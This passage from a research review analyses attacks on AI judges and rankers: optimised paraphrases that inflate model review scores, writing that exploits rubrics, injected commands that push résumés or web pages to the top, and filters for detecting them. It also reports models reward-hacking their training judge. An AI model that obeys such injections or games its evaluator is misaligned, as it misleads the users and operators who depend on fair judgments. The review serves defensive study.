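A rewriting model produces eight paraphrases of the abstract. The software puts each one into the paper, rebuilds the PDF and has the reviewing model score it eight times. The rewriting model then receives the paraphrases with their average scores and writes eight more intended to score higher. After 32 rounds, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring paraphrase from any round. Kaneko counts 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 reviews per paper.

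A paraphrase $x'$ of the abstract $x$ stays in the search only if

$$\text{sim}(x, x') \geq 0.85 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{PPL}(x') \leq 1.2 \cdot \text{PPL}(x)$$

Here sim is BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. PPL is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words in a text. The similarity condition is meant to preserve the meaning, and the perplexity condition keeps the prose natural.

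GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Sonnet 4 acted as reviewers, using the instructions that five conferences give to human reviewers. For each conference, Kaneko collected 128 manuscripts that the conference had not accepted and that the models had scored below half the maximum. The table shows average scores for four of the conferences, for the rewriting models that were weakest and strongest overall.

| Conference (scale) | Original | Plain paraphrase | Search with Qwen 3 | Search with Sonnet 4 |
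|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (1–6) | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| ICML (1–5) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| ICLR (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| AAAI (1–8) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

At the fifth conference, ACL, the average rose from 2.1 to 2.8 with Qwen 3 and to 3.5 with Sonnet 4. Plain paraphrasing used the same number of paraphrases but no feedback from the reviewer, so most of the gain comes from the feedback.

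Sonnet 4 did up to 0.4 points better than this in a second set of runs. It had the whole paper in one set and only the abstract in the other, but Kaneko's table and text contradict each other on which set went better. The table's labels are probably swapped, because its full-paper column includes scores for two models that never saw the full paper. If so, the scores above come from attackers that saw only the abstract.

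Some of the gain may be due to chance. The papers were chosen because they had scored low, so some would have scored higher on a second reading anyway. The highest of several hundred noisy scores is also partly luck. Testing a paraphrase on a different reviewer removes that luck. Averaged over the five conferences, whose scales differ, the original papers scored 2.7. The paraphrases scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with other reviewers, so the gain that transferred was 0.5 to 1.1 points. Plain paraphrasing gained about 0.4 points at the four conferences in the table, so at the low end the search added very little.

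To check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, three PhD students compared 64 of them with the originals and rated each pair from 0 (completely different) to 2 (the same). Their averages were 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, close to those for plain paraphrases. The rewrites mostly kept their meaning, but an average of about 1.7 means that the students saw some difference in somewhere between 13% and 27% of their comparisons. Even a small difference can matter in an abstract, for instance if a paraphrase drops the word "preliminary".

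Kaneko also compared the model's scores with human reviewers' scores for the ICLR papers. The model scored the papers 0.4 points lower than the humans did before the attack and roughly one to two points higher after it. But the reviewers had read the original abstracts, so the comparison can't show how they would have scored the new ones.

Changing only the abstract keeps the paper's methods and evidence exactly as they were. However, Kaneko did not test whether changes to the introduction or the methods would add to the effect. The result also may not carry over to a short argument, which has no body of evidence behind it. Rewording the whole of a short argument can easily change its premises.

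Far fewer attempts may be enough. Yang and colleagues allowed 25 rounds, in each of which a program chose one of eight kinds of stylistic edit, such as a change of length or tone. The program has to balance edits that have worked before against edits it has hardly tried. It picks the edit $b$ with the highest value of

$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_b + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_b^{-1} x}$$

where $x$ is a list of numbers representing the question and the current answer. The term on the left is the predicted gain in score. The square root is a bonus, which shrinks as the program tries that edit on similar answers, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

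Selecting edits this way contributed less than the edits themselves. For four of the five judges reviewing papers, choosing edits at random achieved over 80% of the full method's gain. The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. The full method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score from 5.28 to 7.44, but o3-mini's only from 7.43 to 7.67, and plain rewriting alone raised o3-mini's to 7.53.

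All five judges gave higher scores to longer answers and italics. Their other preferences differed, with Gemini and Qwen rewarding special characters and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalising them. Yang and colleagues found that rewrites that succeeded on one judge often failed on others, while Kaneko's paraphrases kept a third to three-fifths of their gain on other judges. This could be partly because Kaneko's attack had to stay within normal academic prose, which gave it less chance to exploit one model's formatting preferences.

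### Writing to the rubric

A rubric is the written list of criteria that a judge applies. Publishing it is fair to authors, but it also lets them see what to imitate.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measured how easy rubrics are to exploit. An attacking model reads one criterion and writes a response that should score well on it while defeating its purpose. Suppose a rubric asks for answers that are helpful, factual and clear. A fluent answer about a shop's returns policy might then score well although it promises 60 days and the policy allows 30. A second model scores the response from 0 to 10. A third model, which sees neither the score nor the attacker's strategy, decides whether the response really is an exploit. The verified fool rate is

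$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[J(p_i, x_i, r) \geq 7]\; V(p_i, x_i, r)$$

where $J$ is the judge's score for response $x_i$ to prompt $p_i$ under criterion $r$, and $V$ is 1 for a confirmed exploit and 0 otherwise.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and 500 attempts per criterion, the rate at which bad responses got high scores ranged from 30% to 52% across rubrics from six sources. The texts were chatbot responses that the attacker wrote from scratch, so the rate doesn't measure how much an author would gain by rewording an existing response.

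Roy and colleagues suggest that specific criteria are easier to exploit because they give the attacker a precise target. The results only partly support this. The rubric source with the highest rate had about three very general criteria. The source with the lowest rate had criteria that applied to only 3% of prompts, so they were of limited use to anyone. Editing the criteria in Roy and colleagues' own rubric, for example by capping the score when a response has a stated fault, reduced its rate from 46.4% to 36.0%.

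These rates depend on the model that confirms the exploits. When it labelled a response an exploit, a majority of three human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time. If that agreement rate holds throughout, about 34 of the 46.4 percentage points were exploits that people would recognise. Any exploits the model missed would add to that figure.

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from existing texts. Its creative-writing test is the closest to judging essays. The judge had a rubric and an example of good writing, and an attack succeeded if it raised a piece's score by at least half a point. The table shows the percentage of pieces for which the attack succeeded, and the "no attack" column shows how often an unchanged piece gained at least half a point.

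| Judge | No attack | Copying the example's format | Copying the example's approach | Exploiting gaps in the rubric | Exploiting overlap between criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 12 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 | 19 | 45 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 20 | 44 | 15 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B | 19 | 28 | 52 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 22 | 53 | 18 | 34 |

Copying the example's approach worked best against every judge except GPT-4o mini, where it tied. Authors usually can't do this because they don't see the judge's example, but they may well see the rubric. Compared with no attack, exploiting gaps in the rubric succeeded 8 to 12 percentage points more often, and exploiting overlap between criteria, where strength on one raises the marks for others, succeeded 14 to 26 points more often.

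QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, the two judges that reason at length before answering, were the easiest to mislead by copying the example's approach. They were also more vulnerable in a role-playing test, where the judge deducted points for specific faults. Exploiting gaps in that test succeeded 25% to 30% of the time against them, compared with 13% to 15% without an attack, but made almost no difference to the other three judges. The paper calls this effect negligible, which is true only of those three.

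In a broader test with 1,056 pairs of responses, GPT-4o mini rewrote the worse response in each pair to suit the rubric. Judges that could see the rubric then picked the better response less often, by 2.5 to 7.3 percentage points. But five of the six judges also became less accurate when they could not see the rubric, so part of the effect must not depend on seeing it. Some of the rewritten responses may have become the better ones in their pairs. Because the experiment kept the original labels, it would count a judge that correctly chose one of these as wrong.

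A model can also learn to write to a rubric without anyone planning it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training models on medical and science rubrics, with one judge's scores as the reward. A stronger judge's scores showed that the models were learning to satisfy the first judge without writing better responses. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier researchers saw models mislead the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work. A student could do the same by ending an essay with a paragraph on how well it meets each criterion.

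### Emotional and fallacious wording in arguments

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) used real arguments in English and German from parliamentary debates, an online portal and an existing research collection. They made 250 pairs of arguments that took the same side on the same topic, one emotional and the other not. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the unemotional one to be more moving. Readers judged the content of a sample of the rewritten arguments to be nearly identical to the originals, rating the similarity 4.5 out of 5.

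People judged which of two arguments was more convincing, then judged again with one or both arguments rewritten. Emotion counted as helping if an argument did worse in the comparison when it was made calmer, or better when it was made more moving.

The verdict did not change in 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In political debates, emotion helped about 8 percentage points more often than it hurt, but in a German collection about subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%.

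Eleven language models showed a broadly similar pattern, with verdicts unchanged in about 48% to 68% of cases. For ten of them, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt. But the models were poor at predicting the effect on a particular pair. Their macro F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.49 on tasks with three possible answers, where guessing would give about 0.33.

Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise. On the online portal's arguments, emotional wording helped in roughly 18% of cases and hurt in roughly 18%. Inconsistent readers would also produce this pattern, and the experiment did not measure how often people change their verdict when they judge the same unaltered pair twice. Emotional wording is therefore an unreliable attack at most, and on a factual topic it may make the author somewhat less credible.

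Fallacies are a different matter, because a fallacious argument is flawed whatever its tone. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, built a benchmark called LoFa, with 1,952 factual questions and about 19,500 arguments for wrong answers, each using one of ten fallacies. The test first checks that a model knows the right answer and that it doesn't accept the wrong one from a bare assertion. The model then reads up to three fallacious arguments and answers the question again after each. Its resistance is

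$$\text{LFR@}k = \frac{\text{valid trials with no wrong answer after } k \text{ arguments}}{\text{valid trials}}$$

where a valid trial is one in which the model passed both checks. The table gives this percentage after three arguments for six of the fallacies, on a set of 488 questions.

| Fallacy | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation (shifting a word's meaning) | 19.3 | 65.3 | 92.2 |
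| Straw man (distorting the other side's view) | 46.3 | 61.5 | 86.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 81.1 | 39.2 | 74.0 |
| Hasty generalisation | 71.5 | 78.9 | 95.7 |
| Ad hominem (attacking the person) | 82.3 | 70.0 | 90.6 |
| Red herring (changing the subject) | 90.4 | 85.1 | 96.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that models handle poor evidence better than distraction and distortion. The table supports this only for equivocation and straw men, and mainly for Llama. All three models resisted red herrings well, though these are the clearest form of distraction. The weaknesses seem to vary by model. Appeals to authority swayed GPT-4 more than any other fallacy did, but Llama mostly resisted them.

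The arguments also contain facts that another model invented to make them convincing. A model may therefore change its answer because of the false evidence rather than the fallacy. Testing arguments with the same invented facts but sound reasoning would have separated the two effects.

LoFa measures whether fallacies change a model's answers, but a judge of arguments can disagree with an essay's conclusion and still rank the essay first. A model might keep the right answer and still give a fallacious argument high marks for its style, or change its answer and still mark the reasoning down. The results show which fallacies can mislead a model, but a separate test would be needed to show whether they also raise an argument's ranking.

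### Where better writing becomes manipulation

Ocampo and colleagues count effectiveness as part of argument quality, and a judge has to consider wording to assess it well. But a rewording that doesn't change the premises or the reasoning shouldn't raise an argument's score for cogency, however many readers it persuades.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a judge in court must be open to persuasion without letting the advocates' skill decide the case. They took 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, had four models argue each side, and asked 20 configurations of judge models to decide. The advocates were assigned sides at random, so the merits of the cases should roughly cancel out. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% of the time before the least persuadable judge and over 90% of the time before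 the most persuadable.

A weak advocate might lose because it misses the best points, so Suttle and Lillis repeated the experiment after giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case. If missing points were the main problem, the stronger advocate's advantage should have shrunk a lot. Among the ten configurations that used large models, the average advantage changed by less than three percentage points. This suggests that the judges were responding mainly to how the advocates made their points. But that includes logic as well as style, and an advocate that reasons more carefully from the same material ought to win more often.

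One way to separate what a rewording deserves from what it doesn't is to treat the score as a sum. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Better writing raises $r_{\text{true}}$ and manipulation raises $B$. For an argument, one could make the same subtraction as RobustJudge, taking the rise in quality away from the rise in score, but separately for each dimension and with blind human ratings.

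Suppose a writer makes the last sentence of the free-bus argument more moving. Human readers raise their score for the argument's effectiveness from 3.2 to 3.7 and leave their score for its cogency at 2.8. The judge raises effectiveness from 3.2 to 4.0 and cogency from 2.8 to 3.3. By the human scores, the rewrite deserved 0.5 of the judge's 0.8-point increase in effectiveness and none of its 0.5-point increase in cogency, a difference that a single overall score would not show.

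Asking the judge for separate scores may not be enough, because a judge can let one dimension influence another. The overlap attacks in *Curse of Knowledge* relied on this. The score an argument deserves also depends on the audience. Chen and Eger's evidence suggests that the same emotional touch could improve a speech in parliament but weaken an argument about health.

None of the rewording experiments made this comparison in full, but Kaneko's came close. The annotators rated the searched paraphrases and the plain ones about equally for meaning and naturalness, yet the model reviewers often scored the searched ones more than a point higher. Better writing seems unlikely to explain that gap, though the annotators did not rate clarity or persuasiveness, which might have differed.

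Judges also respond to substance. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models changed their answers more often when a user's objection gave fuller reasons. But casual disagreement with no reasons could be even more effective, so a changed answer does not by itself show that the model evaluated the reasons.

A rhetorical tone is not a reliable sign of manipulation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 ways of writing a misleading explanation for judges that also look at images. A plain, confident description could mislead the judges as much as an emotional appeal. Three models gave largely similar ratings of how rhetorical the explanations were, but these ratings had almost no correlation (0.04 at most) with how badly the judges were misled.

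A judge that sees only an argument's text can't tell whether an expert really checked the figures or the author made the expert up. Mentioning a real check gives readers a reason to trust the figures, but an invented expert adds a false premise, so the argument's cogency should fall even if more people find it convincing.

The text doesn't show the author's intention either. A student who asks a chatbot to tidy up their English may hand in the same essay as one who wants to exploit the judge's bias toward polished prose.

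## Rankings with many candidates and several attackers

In a ranking, one author can move up only if another moves down, so a successful attack lowers at least one rival even if it never mentions them. If every author attacks, all their scores can rise without changing the ranking. An attack's value therefore depends on who else is attacking.

In the earlier example, arguments A, B, C and D scored 4.1, 3.8, 3.5 and 2.9, and an attack added 1.0 to a score, capped at 5. The table shows what happens to D as other authors use the attack too.

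| Authors who attack | Resulting order | D's place |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| D | A, D, B, C | 2 |
| C and D | C, A, D, B | 3 |
| B, C and D | B, C, A, D | 4 |
| All four | A, B, C, D | 4 |

When all four attack, the order is the same as when none do. Each author still has a reason to attack, because attacking never lowers an author's rank, and A drops to third if only A doesn't attack. If the attack adds 2.1 instead, all four arguments reach 5, so the ranking carries no information.

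The order stays the same in the last row only because the attack adds the same amount to every argument. If D's attack adds 2.1 and the others' attacks add 1.0, D ties with A for first place. A ranking in which everyone attacks can therefore measure skill at attacking.

### Commands aimed at pairs, sets and lists

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) introduced two injections against models that rank search results. One is a command to name the attacked passage as the most relevant. The other redefines relevance so that the attacked passage fits the definition. Yin and colleagues tested both on more models, asking them to compare two passages, pick the best of four or put four in order. The table gives the percentage of valid outputs that put the attacked passage first when the injection was at the end of a web passage.

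| Judge | Pair, command | Pair, new definition | Best of four, command | Best of four, new definition | List of four, new definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 5.3 | no valid lists |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2 | 38.2 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 8.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1 | 71.0 | 94.9 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
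| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

(The table leaves out the command in lists, because an error in the original text forced the researchers to use a different wording there.)

Larger models were mostly easier to manipulate. In the Gemma 3 family, the command's success rate in pairs rose from 16% at 1 billion parameters to 99% at 27 billion. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was an exception, since the command worked on it 99.9% of the time.

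Pairwise comparison gave almost no protection against the command, although Raina and colleagues had found it hard to attack with phrases found by search. Part of the difference may come from the judge, because Raina and colleagues ran their comparison attacks on FlanT5-XL, the most resistant model in this table.

Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, so one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that this makes it less likely to follow whatever comes last. Another possible explanation is that Flan-T5 is worse at following instructions in general, which would explain why it never produced a valid list. It was still a useful ranker, scoring 0.695 on nDCG@10 for clean web passages, against 0.716 for Qwen3-32B.

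The injection's position in the passage made little difference in most pairwise tests. The main exception was Qwen3-32B, where moving the new definition from the end to the beginning cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 58%. Injections at the end often did 10 to 20 points better when the judge picked the best of four. When the models ranked sets of 100 passages by repeatedly picking the best of four, an injection at the end did significantly more damage for 14 of the 15 models.

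One of the collections, Touché-2020, consists of arguments. The attacks worked less often there than on a collection of biomedical papers whose texts were about half as long. Length may be part of the reason, since an injection makes up a smaller part of a long text, but it can't be the only factor, because the attacks worked even less often on a collection of scientific claims with texts shorter than Touché's. Even for Touché, the judge had to choose the text most relevant to a query. A weak argument can still be relevant, so these results don't show how often an injection would succeed if the judge were choosing the best argument.

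### The number of candidates

RobustJudge includes a small test of whether adding more candidates protects the ranking. Li and colleagues had one model, OpenChat-3.5, pick the best of two to ten summaries of news articles or code. The model picked the attacked summary much less often with three candidates than with two, which was the sharpest drop, and the rate generally stayed lower in larger sets.

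A judge choosing at random would produce the same pattern. The rate would fall by 17 points with the third candidate and by less with each one after that, so a fall of up to 17 points after adding the third candidate is no evidence that it weakened the attack.

Yin and colleagues' results are also evidence against a simple rule for how the number of candidates affects an attack. On Qwen3-8B, the new definition succeeded 8% of the time in pairs and 84% of the time in sets of four. On the largest models, it nearly always succeeded in both. Adding candidates reduces an author's chance of winning by luck, but a judge that obeys the injection will pick the attacked text from a list of any length.

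### Unrelated text in passages that still rank first

An attacker may want to get a message to the top of a list without improving the text that carries it. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted random sentences into passages that answered a search query well, and also inserted the query or its keywords into random passages. They tested nine search models, which score each passage's relevance without writing a verdict, and two language-model judges, which scored passages from 0 to 3.

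The altered passage with one random sentence at the start still ranked in the top five 33% to 74% of the time, depending on the search model, but it ranked first at most 10% of the time. Pasting in the query worked better for reaching first place. One search model ranked a passage of scrambled words first in 48% of cases when the query appeared three times at the beginning.

The language-model judges had the opposite weakness. Pasting the query into random passages almost never fooled them, but when good passages contained a random sentence, GPT-4o gave 53% of them a perfect score and 98% at least a 2. The Llama 3.1 8B judge gave 23% a perfect score. Random sentences usually worked better at the start of a passage than at the end, whereas the commands tested by Yin and colleagues worked better at the end.

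It is debatable how many of GPT-4o's high scores were mistakes, because a passage that answers the query is still relevant after gaining an irrelevant sentence. Like the tests of injection against rankers, this study measures relevance, not argument quality. A judge of arguments would have more reason to deduct marks for the addition, because cogency requires premises that bear on the conclusion.

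### Pushing a rival down

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) introduced the term "preference manipulation attack" for text that makes a model favour the attacker's product over its competitors. They built 50 web pages on made-up cameras, books and news, and asked the AI search tools Bing Copilot and Perplexity about them.

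In one test, Bing always recommended both of two similar cameras until one camera's page contained a hidden injection. It then recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other. Because Bing had already recommended the attacker's camera every time, the whole benefit must have come from lowering the rival's rate, to about 40% or less.

The attack text can be on a different page from the one that benefits. In another test, a separate page contained instructions for Bing to report news only from one invented newspaper. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks on product recommendations. But instructions to leave out just one named news story worked about as often as the direct attacks. Nestaas and colleagues think the newspaper test had lower rates because excluding every other source is a harder goal.

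In 80% of the successful newspaper attacks, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the injection. A user would have had no hint of where the bias came from, and the newspaper could have denied any involvement.

Some attacks contained no command. Accusing competitors of serious misconduct in the description of a news plugin (an add-on that fetches news) was enough to make a model choose that plugin over others, though ordinary self-praise was not.

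This kind of attack is difficult to rule out for arguments, because authors are often expected to criticise rival arguments. If the free-bus argument shares a prompt with an argument against free buses, its author may fairly object that the opposing argument ignores traffic. The judge can check that objection against the opposing text, but it can't check a claim that the opponent plagiarised the argument, so the safest policy is to give such claims no weight. These tests used products and news, and did not measure how judges of arguments respond to accusations.

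### Several attackers at once

Most experiments keep the rivals fixed. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), an automated attacker repeatedly edited one web page while the other pages stayed the same. In one run with Sonnet 5, the attacker wrote that repeating the same claim had made the page drop out of the ranking. It changed its approach, and the page ranked first in the ninth round. The researchers confirmed 62 first-place rankings in total, but in a real market the rivals could have edited their pages too.

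*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) criticises earlier work for another simplification, assuming that the attacked text is already on the list the model reads. A web page gets onto that list only if an ordinary search retrieves it first. The simplification matters less for an essay contest or a conference, where every submission normally reaches the judge.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct measurement with several attackers. Two models ranked ten artificial résumés for an IT support job. The injection was either a sentence of praise or a command to rank the candidate above all others. In one pool, every candidate had five years of experience. In the other, five had ten years and five had five years. The table shows how many places a single attacker gained on average.

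| Judge and injection | Equal candidates | More experienced attacker | Less experienced attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.16 | 1.46 | 3.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, command | 4.09 | 1.96 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4o mini, praise | 0.64 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini, command | 2.36 | 1.03 | 2.64 |
| Always taking first place | 4.50 | 2.00 | 7.00 |

The last row is calculated on the assumption that the clean ranking puts the five more experienced candidates on top. DeepSeek came close to the calculated result with the command, so a candidate with half the experience usually moved to the top or near it. The paper concludes that injection is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality. This holds for three of the four combinations but not for DeepSeek with the command, where the two groups' average gain was 4.23 places.

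One of the GPT-4o mini figures is probably wrong. The paper reports that praise helped equal candidates in only 7.4% of rounds. For an average gain of 0.64 places across all rounds, the résumé would have had to climb an average of at least 8.6 places when the praise worked, and the maximum is nine.

Baxi and colleagues then put the same injection in more of the résumés. With equal candidates and DeepSeek as the judge, the gain shrank steadily, and the share of attackers who moved up approached zero once about eight of the ten attacked. Some of this is arithmetic. If $k$ of $N$ equal candidates attack and take the top $k$ places, their average gain is

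$$\frac{N+1}{2} - \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{N-k}{2}$$

which is 4.5 places for one attacker in ten, 1 place for eight, and 0 for ten. No attack, however strong, can beat this.

But arithmetic doesn't explain why so few attackers moved up. With eight attackers, two-thirds would start below at least one of the two clean résumés and would rise if they overtook it. The near-zero success rate suggests that the judge mostly stopped responding to the injection once nearly every résumé contained it.

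Honest rewriting also becomes less effective as more people do it. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) had a model polish web documents, then measured how early an AI search answer cited them. For shop products, the best method moved documents up 0.36 places when it was applied to only one document, and close to nothing when it was applied to all ten.

The benchmark includes 142 debate questions, with text snippets from both sides. On these questions, no rewriting method produced a significant gain with either of the two models tested. With GPT-4o mini, more fluent prose moved a snippet up 0.32 places and a more authoritative tone moved it up 0.01, while added statistics moved it down 0.80. Putting a snippet at the top of the model's input moved it up 1.54 places. The order in which an operator presents the texts can therefore matter more than any change an honest author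 makes to the wording, although an early citation doesn't mean that the model judged the text to be better.

The damage is greater when only the weaker candidates attack. When Yin and colleagues put injections in every irrelevant passage and left the relevant ones clean, average nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295. The plain keyword search that had supplied the passages scored 0.506, so using the models made the ranking worse. Yin and colleagues consider this setup unrealistic because one attacker would have to control all those passages. But a contest would look similar if the entrants with good arguments were honest and many others cheated.

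### Whether authors would hold back

Nestaas and colleagues describe the competition between attackers as a prisoner's dilemma. In their test with four competing listings, a listing did better by attacking, however many of the others attacked. But when all four attacked, each was recommended less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything.

The total could shrink because a search tool can recommend several products or none. A strict ranking always has a first place and a last place, so the authors as a group can't lose places. They lose only the effort they put into attacking, unless readers stop trusting the ranking.

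In all of these experiments, the researchers decided who attacked. Work on whether authors would choose to attack, or hold back for fear of retaliation, has so far been theoretical. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two rivals who share a market worth 1 and compete repeatedly. An attack succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$. If both rivals' attacks succeed, the market shrinks to a fraction $\beta$ of its value. The last two columns show an example with $\beta = 0.4$ and $c = 0.1p$.

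| Who attacks | One author's payoff | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $\tfrac12$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This author only | $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{p}{2} - c$ | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| The rival only | $\tfrac{1-p}{2}$ | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Both | $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} - c$ | 0.17 | 0.44 |

In a single round, attacking is better whatever the rival does. In repeated rounds, suppose that each author holds back until the other attacks, and from then on always attacks. Holding back then pays if

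$$\delta \ge \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the value of the next round relative to this one. The threshold is 0.52 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.68 when $p$ is 0.3. Two authors with $\delta = 0.6$ would therefore leave the strong attack alone and use the weak one. A weak attack does less damage when both use it, so the threat of retaliation is less frightening. Hu concludes that a defence which only lowers the success rate can sometimes encourage attacks.

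More attacks don't necessarily mean more harm, though. When both authors attack, the market's expected loss is $(1-\beta)p^2$, which is 49% with the strong attack and 5% with the weak one. An operator might reasonably prefer frequent weak attacks to a truce that could break down.

The model also assumes that rivals see each other's attacks, which Hu acknowledges is the best case for restraint. Authors at a conference rarely see hidden text in a competing submission, and a student who sits one exam has no later round to consider. For them, the more useful result is that a higher cost of attacking always makes restraint easier to sustain. ICML's rule that one injection can get all of an author's papers rejected raises that cost if the organisers can detect the injection.

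## Detecting manipulated text and hardening the judge

An operator can check each text before the judge reads it, or make the judge harder to influence, without changing the scoring or ranking method. RobustJudge compared eight of these defences, and every filter that at least halved the attacks' success rate also rejected a third or more of the honest texts.

### Improbable text

Phrases found by automated search often read as nonsense, so one obvious check is whether a language model finds the text improbable. Raina and colleagues measure this as

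$$\text{perp}(x) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x)$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens and $P(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. Most researchers take the exponential of this quantity and call that perplexity, which changes the scale but not the order of the texts.

They mixed clean summaries and dialogue replies with an equal number of attacked copies, computed the measure with Mistral-7B, and flagged every text above a threshold. They scored the filter by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that contain an attack) and recall (the share of attacked texts that the filter flags). The best F1 for each phrase was between 0.70 and 0.82.

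Raina and colleagues call this fairly effective, but the even mix makes F1 look better than it is. A filter that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so 0.70 is barely an improvement. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, the false alarm rate follows from precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

It was 23% for the phrase that was easiest to detect and 85% for the hardest.

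Most authors don't attack, which makes false alarms a bigger problem in practice. If a share $\pi$ of texts contain an attack, the share of flagged texts that really do is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

In the best case, the filter has a recall of 85% and a false alarm rate of 23%. If 10 of 1,000 essays contain an attack, it catches eight or nine of them but also flags about 231 essays with no attack, so fewer than 4% of the flagged essays are attacks. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

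Short phrases are hard to detect because the measure averages over the whole text. Suppose a 200-token essay averages 3 and its author appends five strange tokens that average 11. The essay's average rises only to 3.2, but the last 20 tokens average 5. A windowed check would detect this because it measures each stretch of text separately. But honest essays also have improbable stretches, such as a list of foreign names, and checking more windows creates more chances of a false alarm.

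Maloyan and Namiot combine both approaches, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They flag a text if its exponentiated perplexity is below 5 or above 100, or if the values for its 50-token windows have a standard deviation above 20. The last rule would probably flag many honest essays, because GPT-2 is weak and often gives ordinary prose a perplexity of several dozen.

Fluent attacks defeat both versions. Kaneko allowed perplexity to rise to 1.2 times its original value, which is about the same increase that the five strange tokens cause in the example. A rewrite can also spread the increase over the entire abstract, so no single window stands out.

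### Pattern filters and detector models

A pattern filter searches for wording typical of injections, such as a request to disregard earlier instructions or a demand for a particular number. Maloyan and Namiot's filter then deletes the passage or replaces it with neutral text. This takes almost no computation, and the operator can show an author exactly what matched. But the filter misses any wording not on its list, and it can match innocent text. As printed, one of the patterns matches the words "give a", so it would flag an essay in which the writer asks the council to "give a reason" for charging bus fares. An essay about prompt injection could trigger the filter just by quoting an example.

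A detector model learns from examples, so it may recognise wording that nobody listed. Maloyan and Namiot trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on 10,000 adversarial and harmless prompts. They flagged a text if the model's attack score was at least 0.8. The table shows the percentage of attacks that got past each check.

| Check | Plain command | Rare words, then command | Three-part injection | Automated search |
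|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 45.3 | 38.2 | 52.7 | 58.4 |
| Pattern filter | 32.1 | 42.5 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| Detector model | 39.8 | 45.6 | 61.2 | 67.5 |
| All three | 18.5 | 22.3 | 35.6 | 42.1 |

The pattern filter did best against the plain command, but 32.1% of these commands still got through. This is odd because the paper's own example contains wording on the filter's list. Either the commands varied or the filter used in the experiment differed from the printed one.

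The three checks tend to miss the same attacks, so Maloyan and Namiot are only partly right to call them complementary. If the checks' mistakes were independent, a plain command would get past all three 5.8% of the time (0.453 × 0.321 × 0.398) and a searched attack 25.1% of the time. The actual rates were 18.5% and 42.1%.

An attack that gets past the filters still has to influence the judge. When attackers controlled only the submitted text, searched attacks succeeded 53.2% of the time. If getting past the filters and influencing the judge were unrelated, about 22% of searched attacks would do both. The real figure could be lower, since wording subtle enough to escape a filter may have less effect on the judge.

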